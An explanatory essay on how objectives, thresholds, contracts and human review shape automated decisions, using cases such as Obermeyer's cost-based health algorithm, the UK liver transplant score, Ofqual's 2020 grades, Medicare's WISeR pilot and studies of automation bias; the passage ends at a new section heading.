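A clinic can ask a patient how she would like to get her test results, but she never sees most of the choices that determine how its software treats her. If the software renews prescriptions, its developers gave it an objective. This might be to predict which patients will be in hospital within 30 days, which leaves out a patient who will only feel sick every morning. The developers or the clinic also decided how many needless appointments to accept to avoid missing one kidney problem. The software will have constraints, such as a ban on renewing opioids, and defaults, such as a three-month supply unless the patient asks for less. If it is a chatbot, its developer has also trained it to behave in a certain way, which affects how it responds when a patient mentions that she skips tablets to save money. It might warn her of the danger, suggest a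 cheaper drug or pass her remark on to the clinic.

### How bad each mistake is

Software that attaches a probability to each case still needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a patient needs a doctor before renewal, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, with both losses measured in the same unit, whether money, hours or something else.

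If the software flags the patient, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the flag is a mistake only if she didn't need a doctor. If it doesn't flag her, the average cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, *p*\*. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer set out similar reasoning for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980).

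Suppose a clinic's software gives 600 requests a 1% chance of needing a doctor, 250 a 4% chance, 100 a 15% chance and 50 a 60% chance. If these figures are calibrated, 61 of the 1,000 requests need a doctor.

| How many false alarms one miss is worth | Threshold | Requests flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 31 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 150 | 105 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 400 | 345 | 6 |
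| 200 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 939 | 0 |

The software is the same in every row, so a vendor who reports only its accuracy leaves out what may matter most to patients. A clinic that keeps the default setting accepts someone else's view of how much a missed patient matters.

The formula can also be used in reverse, since a threshold of *p*\* implies that a miss is (1 − *p*\*) ÷ *p*\* times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic that lets software renew everything below 15% is therefore treating one missed patient as about as bad as 5.7 needless reviews. Its doctors may never have discussed this ratio, and some would probably be shocked by it.

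Doctors and patients might also disagree about where to set the threshold for a flag, because false alarms take up doctors' evenings while missed cases harm patients. How much harm each kind of error does also depends on what happens after the flag, so a school that uses the same dropout scores to offer counselling and to fill its demanding courses needs two thresholds.

A miscalibrated score can change these weights without anyone intending it. If the software gives one group of patients half the probability it should, a 2% threshold works like a 4% threshold for them. The clinic then treats a miss in that group as 24 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with about 50 times for everyone else.

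### Cost in place of need

No threshold can fix software that predicts the wrong thing. Many American health systems use commercial software to pick patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that give them extra help, such as phone calls from a nurse and appointments at short notice. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who received the same score from one widely used product. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

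The developers had trained the software to predict what each patient's care would cost. Two women might have equally bad diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and costs her insurer $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work, skips appointments and costs $7,000. Software that predicts both figures perfectly will offer the extra help to the woman who already gets more care. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software favored white patients in the same way on a large scale. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

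An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because the software predicted costs well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point and argues that cost is an ethically inadequate stand-in for need wherever access to care is unequal. That seems right if the programme is meant to help the sickest patients. An insurer whose programme is meant to save money has a reason to predict cost, but it should have to defend that aim openly.

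The manufacturer chose the objective, and the health systems accepted it by buying the product. Patients couldn't object, because a patient who never gets a call from a nurse doesn't know that she was ruled out because of a score. Researchers who could compare the scores with the medical records did object. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original finding concerns a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, so other hospitals can't assume that their own software has a gap of the same size. They can check by comparing how ill patients from different groups are at the same score.

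### Who should get the next liver

People could easily agree that the system should predict health instead of cost. Agreement is harder when treatment is scarce and any change in the objective takes treatment away from someone.

According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the National Health Service (NHS) considered three goals for allocating livers from dead donors. Giving priority to need means the sickest patients go first, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low but may use livers on people who won't live long afterwards. Giving priority to utility means choosing whoever would live longest with the liver, which disadvantages the sickest. In 2018 the NHS adopted the third goal, benefit, which is the difference a transplant would make to how long the patient lives. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, offers many livers to whichever patient on the national list has the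 highest Transplant Benefit Score for that liver.

The calculation doesn't quite match the goal. It compares survival with and without a transplant over only five years, because data for that period were easy to get. PSC Support's *Share your view on how livers are offered* notes that a patient who would gain 30 years after a transplant therefore scores the same on that factor as one who would gain six. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.

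| Years of life | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 1 | 2.5 |
| With a transplant, counting only the first five years | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Benefit over five years | 3.5 | 2 |
| With a transplant, counting the whole of life | 12 | 35 |
| Benefit over the whole of life | 11 | 32.5 |

The younger patient gains about three times as much but comes second. A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

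BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap had been about 40 days under the old system, so the gap roughly quadrupled, not the wait as the headline has it. Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had cystic fibrosis, was one of those waiting. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned of the score by accident, that no doctor could override it and there was no appeal, and that the NHS repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the explanation. A web app built by a surgeon who had studied the score let her see for herself how it treated younger patients.

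The scheme has a serious defence. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service must stop patients dying on the list and give livers to those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another.

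McGowan's argument, however, appeals to need, while the official goal is benefit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest why the two have been confused. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the half of the calculation that covers survival after a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, and the score mostly measures who would die soonest without one. Older patients' priority is correct if need is the right goal and they really would die sooner, but the five-year limit is a plain mistake if the goal is extra years of life. Judging whether the score is unfair to the young therefore requires first deciding what goal liver allocation should serve.

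The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Specialists could recognise this error as soon as somebody pointed it out, because no one thinks cancer prolongs life. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant revised it in 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

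Many people also care about things that the score leaves out. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients have often had liver disease since birth or childhood and did nothing to cause it. Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate, and that no committee would want to decide how large a penalty drinkers should get. Yet *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a survey of the public, found that participants valued taking past and future alcohol use into account, along with urgency, age, life years gained and quality of life. Most thought gender and social disadvantage irrelevant. They were split on whether a machine should learn from earlier decisions or follow objectives that people had set. A machine that learned from earlier decisions would spare a committee the embarrassment of naming a penalty for drinkers, but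 it would still apply whatever penalty past doctors had applied.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for a review of how the score weighs age, for quality of life to count, and for experts to check the calculation and publish it in a form patients can follow (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). The official review's draft went a long way towards meeting these requests. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, it recommended that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and it called for a needs-based score with measures of quality of life, a calculator that shows people their priority, and an appeals process. PSC Support also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead on implementing it. Rowe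 had co-written several of the published criticisms of the score.

### Grades that had to fit a national pattern

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020 and ministers cancelled the exams, the government publicly set a constraint on the grades that would replace them. Ofqual's *Executive summary* records that the education secretary told Parliament that pupils would receive calculated grades and that the distribution should follow a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find a method that would achieve this.

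Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their grades were generous overall, and accepting them would have produced far more top grades than usual. Ofqual instead adopted what *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls the direct centre-level performance approach, where a "centre" is a school or college. For larger classes, this method used the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, to set how many of each grade the school should receive. Pupils then received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

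In a school with 20 chemistry pupils where about a tenth usually get an A, the method gives As to the top two pupils in the ranking. The third gets a B however good her work was, unless her year group had stronger earlier results than previous year groups. The national totals come out right, but that doesn't protect any particular pupil, because they would also come out right if the exam boards had drawn the grades by lottery.

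The method lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade. Pupils protested, some outside the education ministry, and the government gave way four days after the A-level results came out. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) takes that decision as its starting point.

Critics often said that the method punished poorer pupils. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar across social groups. Reductions were somewhat larger for better-off pupils at the top two grades, and the reverse was true at lower grades. This is fairly good evidence against the broad accusation, but it doesn't address the narrower one that private schools benefited because they have more small classes, and very small classes kept their teachers' generous grades because there was too little data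 to adjust them. It also doesn't address the complaint of an able pupil at a school with poor past results, which was about her own grade rather than an average.

The constraint was useful because it let universities and employers compare grades from different years on equal terms. After the reversal, about 38% of A-level grades were A or A\*, compared with about 25% in 2019, and some popular courses had more qualified applicants than places. But keeping grades stable mostly hurt pupils who had met their teachers' expectations, and nobody had consulted them. The ministry could have shown pupils and teachers a few worked examples, like the chemistry class, in the spring. They would have raised the same objections while there was still time to act on them.

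### Paying contractors for refusals

A system's values can also come from the contract under which somebody operates it. Original Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatment without asking doctors to get approval first. According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, it began a six-year pilot of advance approval called WISeR on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies use AI to assess requests for selected services. Doctors who don't request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

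DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS chose six companies that have done this work for other insurers. The agency has good reasons to want some control over spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* shows that spending per person on skin substitutes, which are used on wounds, ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, a difference that illness alone seems unlikely to explain. Doctors paid for each treatment also have a motive to provide too many. Approval can also be quick for patients with clear-cut cases. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some private plans approved such requests almost instantly.

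The controversy is about how the companies are paid. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns money when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's rules, and nothing for approvals. To calculate the payment, CMS starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) objects that this gives the companies an incentive to refuse more. According to Ensemble's *The WISeR Model*, House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the pilot the day after CMS named the companies.

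Some invented figures show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a company gets $100 for each refusal that stands, and it refuses ten requests that meet the rules. If doctors or patients get one refusal overturned, the company loses $100 and keeps $900. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, the penalty for that reversal would have to be at least $900, on top of the lost payment. In general, if a share *a* of wrongful refusals is overturned, the penalty for each reversal must be at least (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* times the payment. Taking back the payment is enough only if every wrongful refusal is overturned.

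The pilot's other safeguards therefore matter a great deal. A licensed clinician must confirm each refusal, though the clinician works on the company's side. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate, and can remove them from the pilot. Audits are the most promising safeguard, because an auditor who samples refusals at random will find wrongful ones that patients never challenged. A company that expects to lose its contract over a bad audit could lose much more than $900.

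CMS stresses that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, which is true of the written rules. The incentive would show in doubtful cases, where a reviewer could honestly interpret the rules either way. CMS could test for this by sending the same doubtful requests to the six companies and to reviewers who earn a flat fee, then comparing how many each refuses.

### Layers of control in a chatbot

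Nobody can look up a general chatbot's objective in a contract or formula. The same model may tutor a pupil, draft a letter for a nurse and advise a stranger on a divorce, and several organisations shape its behaviour before anyone types a question. A hypothetical school tutor shows how their influences combine.

| Layer | What it controls | In a school tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained conduct, and limits that the others can't remove | Won't help a pupil make a weapon |
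| Vendor | The product's purpose and standing instructions | Gives a hint before it gives an answer |
| Institution | Who uses it, for what, and with which settings | Switched off during tests; sends pupils in distress to a named counsellor |
| User | Requests within those limits | Explains fractions in Spanish |

Developers have begun to publish their aims for their own layer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, its models should serve what people value, ordinarily taking their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

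Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks the parties who instruct the model. Businesses that build on Claude, called operators, can narrow what it does or change its defaults, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. But an operator can't turn Claude against the users it is serving. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. If a hospital tells its chatbot to discuss only appointments and a patient types that she has taken an overdose, the chatbot should still direct her to help.

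These documents are useful to a hospital or school because they show the limits of what it can decide for itself. But they describe what developers intend, and training achieves that imperfectly. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style in October, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but it makes the system's conduct harder for a buyer to predict, since a rule such as "always give a hint first" is easier to check than a disposition to care about learning.

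A deeper objection is that a private company decides what the system counts as harm or as respect for a user's choices, and every customer inherits those decisions. This is more pressing when the customer is a government. In December 2025, El Salvador and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Five months earlier, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that had exposed the chatbot to outdated instructions for about 16 hours. A fault like that in a national tutor could reach every school in the country within hours, far beyond the single classroom that a teacher with unpleasant opinions affects.

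A ministry has more bargaining power than a single school, so it could insist on approving changes to the tutor's instructions and on seeing how each new version answers a fixed set of questions on, say, the civil war or contraception. But this moves control from the company to the ministry, and some parents will trust the ministry less. Letting teachers switch the tutor off, or set it to ask pupils questions without offering opinions, provides a check on both the company and the ministry.

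### Who should choose

Hospitals usually leave such choices to professional bodies. In the UK, the Liver Advisory Group, made up largely of specialists, writes the liver allocation policy set out in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Specialists know what the data can support and can recognise a forecast that makes no medical sense, but they have no special knowledge of whether ten more years for a 30-year-old are worth more than three for a 65-year-old. They can easily treat that as a technical question. The five-year limit seems to be an example. It entered the score because longer-term data weren't available, and it stayed after patients pointed out what it would do.

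Elected authorities have a better claim to settle questions of that kind. Narayanan and colleagues don't oppose ranking patients by expected benefit, but they think a society should adopt the principle through a democratic process, not because it is convenient to compute. But politicians decide in general terms, while the harm is usually in the details. A minister could tell Parliament that grades should follow the usual pattern without anyone there seeing what that meant for the third pupil in a chemistry class. Congress likewise gave the health secretary broad power to test ways of paying for care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality, and the agency added the payment for refusals later. Majorities can also overlook groups too small to decide an election, such as people with a rare liver disease.

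A panel of the people affected can deal with detailed questions. Lee and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. The charity's staff had been choosing who got each delivery, and a nearby recipient was often not the neediest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a small model of their own views, partly by choosing repeatedly between two possible recipients. For every donation, each model ranked the recipients, and the algorithm added up the rankings like votes. Participants felt that the models represented them, the food was distributed more fairly, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

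A hospital could use the same method to set the weight of a missed cancer against a false alarm, or a school to decide what its advanced class is for. But somebody still has to decide who sits on the panel and how much each vote counts. In Pittsburgh the participants decided how much each vote counted and gave the charity's staff the most weight. That is reasonable for a food charity, but it would be hard to defend in a hospital whose staff gain from fewer false alarms. People who are too ill or too busy to attend get no vote. Participation can also be slow. Narayanan and colleagues describe an American effort to design a kidney allocation system with public involvement, which uncovered flaws that the developers had missed and made the result more legitimate, but took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

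In *Computer Knows Best?*, McDougall (2019) would let each patient make some of these choices. IBM's Watson for Oncology, the paper's example, ranked cancer treatments mainly by survival. A patient who would rather have eight good months than twelve bad ones needs a different ranking, and McDougall worries that doctors and patients will defer to a list built on the wrong priorities. McDougall therefore argues that medical AI should be "value-flexible", so that each patient's priorities shape its recommendations.

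Letting each patient choose the system's settings is attractive where the patient bears nearly all the consequences. It can't work for allocating donor livers, because every candidate would sensibly choose the setting that put them first. Even in cancer care, a frightened patient given a slider from "longer life" to "fewer side effects" has to put a number on something she has never experienced. Many patients will leave the slider where they found it, so whichever institution chose the starting position will have decided for them. Asking about preferences also takes time, so a clinic should reserve such settings for choices on which patients really differ.

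The kind of choice therefore matters more than finding one body to make every choice. When one person's gain is another's loss, as with livers or places in a class, the institution should publish the goal and let a public authority answer for it. Specialists should work out what the goal implies, and a panel should try it on realistic cases before it takes effect. A hospital could handle its mammogram threshold more simply, by publishing the ratio it uses, whether 50 to 1 or another, with the number of false alarms and missed cancers it expects. It could also let a woman who is more worried than most about a missed cancer ask for a radiologist to read her scan as well.

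## Making human review effective

Having a radiologist read a woman's scan in addition to the software doesn't help her unless the radiologist can notice what the software got wrong. A reviewer might miss errors for ordinary reasons. A doctor with ten minutes to review forty prescription renewals prepared by software has 15 seconds for each. A doctor with plenty of time may still have only the record that the software has already read. Approving an order may take one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation. And a doctor who has spent two years approving prepared orders may have lost some of the skill needed to judge them.

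These problems need different remedies, because extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent information, and a refresher course doesn't help one who has only 15 seconds to review a decision.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it also occurs in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients were given unnecessary drugs in 10%.

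In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with training in AI would also follow bad advice. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians could choose to consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases for half of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for physicians given sound advice and 73.3% for those given the faulty set, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

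If the errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. Haste can't fully explain the drop, because the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case.

The course didn't protect them, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that every participant had taken it. The trial therefore can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without access to the model, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

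Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result is the ordinary effect of bad information. A physician who received a wrong laboratory result would presumably do worse too. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports them. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

The reply is persuasive about the cause, but it should reassure a hospital little, because the reviewer's job is to notice bad information. The cause still affects which remedy to choose. If physicians would have trusted the same advice from a colleague, warning them about AI will probably help less than giving them a way to check its advice.

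Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's mistakes. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real software is wrong far less often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the study shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

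A missing warning can mislead people as much as a false one. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 exams with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, provides some evidence on the other side. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when the machine is wrong.

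### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability at a task that a machine has taken over. The most often cited study is Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

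The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The cause of the drop is more uncertain than its size, because the study had no comparison group. Different patients, a seasonal pattern or some other change at the centres could account for part of it.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

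| | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group's higher rate at the end mostly disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. The confidence interval for the experienced group's final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so the rate may really have fallen by several points. This group also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case it would have had little effect on their final rate.

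Pedersen and colleagues also stress that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary drop in vigilance that goes away once people no longer expect help. Such a drop would be less worrying than a loss of skill, but it would still be a problem for review, because hospital reviewers also work with the machine every day and have to notice the occasional case where it fails.

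People who are still learning may even benefit from AI predictions. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments with medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from chest scans. In the first experiment, some novices had AI predictions during training, some while diagnosing cases afterwards, some at both stages and some at neither.

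| AI in training | AI while diagnosing | Accuracy | Change in share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | |
| Yes | No | 71% | 5 points lower |
| No | Yes | 75% | 9 points lower |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 5 points higher |

Novices who had AI at only one stage became more accurate mainly by raising fewer false alarms. They also caught fewer cancers, although the two 5-point changes could be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this.

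In the second experiment, one group had AI help for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked alone. On the last 15 cases, they were 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists.

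He and colleagues suggest that the novices learned because they still had to work out each diagnosis themselves, though their experiments could not confirm this. If they are right, a junior doctor who only approves finished orders may learn much less.

### Tutors who checked every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that put human review into Eedi, an online maths platform whose tutors chat with pupils who get a question wrong. In some sessions a Google model, LearnLM, drafted each message, and a tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers.

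The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The 76.4% in the paper's summary also includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Their pupils did about as well on the same topic as pupils whose tutors worked without AI. They got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the other pupils, but this difference could still be due to chance.

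A high approval rate can mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors weren't looking closely. The researchers report only five factual errors, but they looked for errors among the messages that tutors edited or rewrote. They would not have counted a mistake in one of the 2,691 messages that tutors approved unchanged. The trial also had no sessions in which LearnLM worked unsupervised, so it can't show how much the review added.

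The edits do show that the tutors were useful, largely because they had information about the pupils that the model lacked. About 44% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because the model kept prompting a pupil to explain an answer after the pupil had lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the tutor had helped before, because the model had no record of earlier sessions.

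That advantage could easily disappear. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of the tutors chose the ability to help several pupils at once. If a company used this to give each tutor twenty simultaneous conversations, the tutors would have little time to notice that one pupil was fed up.

### An alert that staff had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches camera footage for guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

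| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint, which names the school district, the police and Omnilert among the defendants.

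The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but the process failed afterwards because the principal hadn't seen the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert, The Banner reported. The district said it had trained its principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it. Fifteen people had received the alert. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and told staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

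The district says principals receive alerts only to keep them informed, but anyone who gets a picture of an apparent gun may feel obliged to act on it. Cancelling an alert should therefore remove it from every phone, and any call to the police should go through the people who reviewed the alert.

Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image and passed it on. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring filters out 96% of the objects its software flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district needed the police. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object in this image a 90% probability of being a gun. That figure is hard to reconcile with the district's record, even though some of the other alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

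Other reviewers have made mistakes. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a system whose vendor employs analysts to confirm each alert before it reaches a school. Reviewers also can't catch a gun that the software never flags. Omnilert's software was running at a Nashville school where a pupil was shot dead in January 2025, but it raised no alarm because the weapon was never visible to the cameras it was monitoring, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

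### Responsible for actions they don't control

The 11 physicians and 14 nurses in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, all working in Germany, assumed they would still have to answer for what happened when an AI system acted for them, even if they had not made the decision. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by an AI's mistake would come to the staff about it, not to the AI.

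Participants also expected checking to become a job of its own. Several doubted they would save time overall, and one nurse worried about being unable to relax after a shift because the system would still be running. The same nurse warned of automation bias: "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works." Participants wanted clear limits on what a system could do alone, an explanation of its actions and a way to intervene when they disagreed.

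Participants were mostly describing what they expected, since few had experience with systems that act on their own. Because they volunteered, they may also have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. Still, if an institution holds a nurse responsible for an automated discharge plan without giving her the time or authority to change it, her review mainly gives the institution someone to blame if the plan is wrong.

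### The point at which review stops helping

Suppose, in an invented case, that a clinic's reviewer catches 60% of the machine's errors but wrongly reverses 3% of its correct decisions. The earlier test of whether review reduces the number of errors then becomes

*e* × 0.60 > (1 − *e*) × 0.03

where *e* is the machine's error rate. Review therefore helps only if *e* is above 0.03 ÷ 0.63, or about 4.8%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

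| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Removed by review | Added by review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 4.8% | 48 | 29 | 29 | 48 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 30 | 34 |

With this reviewer, the total can never fall much below 30, however good the machine becomes.

Human review reduces total errors only if the machine's error rate is above the break-even rate, *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses. A reviewer who catches 60% and wrongly reverses 3% has a break-even rate of 4.8%. A careless reviewer who catches 20% and wrongly reverses 1% has the same break-even rate, because the ratio of *c* to *f* is the same. But if the machine is wrong in 10% of 1,000 decisions, the careless reviewer leaves 89 errors and the first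 reviewer leaves 67.

He and colleagues found that novices who had AI only while diagnosing departed from its wrong advice 67% of the time and from its correct advice 23% of the time. For those who had also trained with it, the figures were 65% and 16%. The two groups' break-even rates are therefore about 26% and 20%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, it would do better without their review. Experienced radiologists would presumably have much lower break-even rates, but a hospital would have to measure them to be sure.

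The break-even rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an uncorrected machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the rate falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 10 × 0.60), or about 0.5%, and the reviewer is worth having even if the machine's error rate is only 1%.

A clinic can also keep the reviewer and have a second doctor check the overrides. When the machine errs in 2% of cases, this reviewer overrides it in about 41 of 1,000 cases and is right in only 12 of them. Suppose the second doctor looks at just those 41, stops four-fifths of the wrong overrides and mistakenly stops two of the right ones. The total falls to about 16 errors, compared with 20 for the machine alone, for very little extra work.

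### Setting up the review

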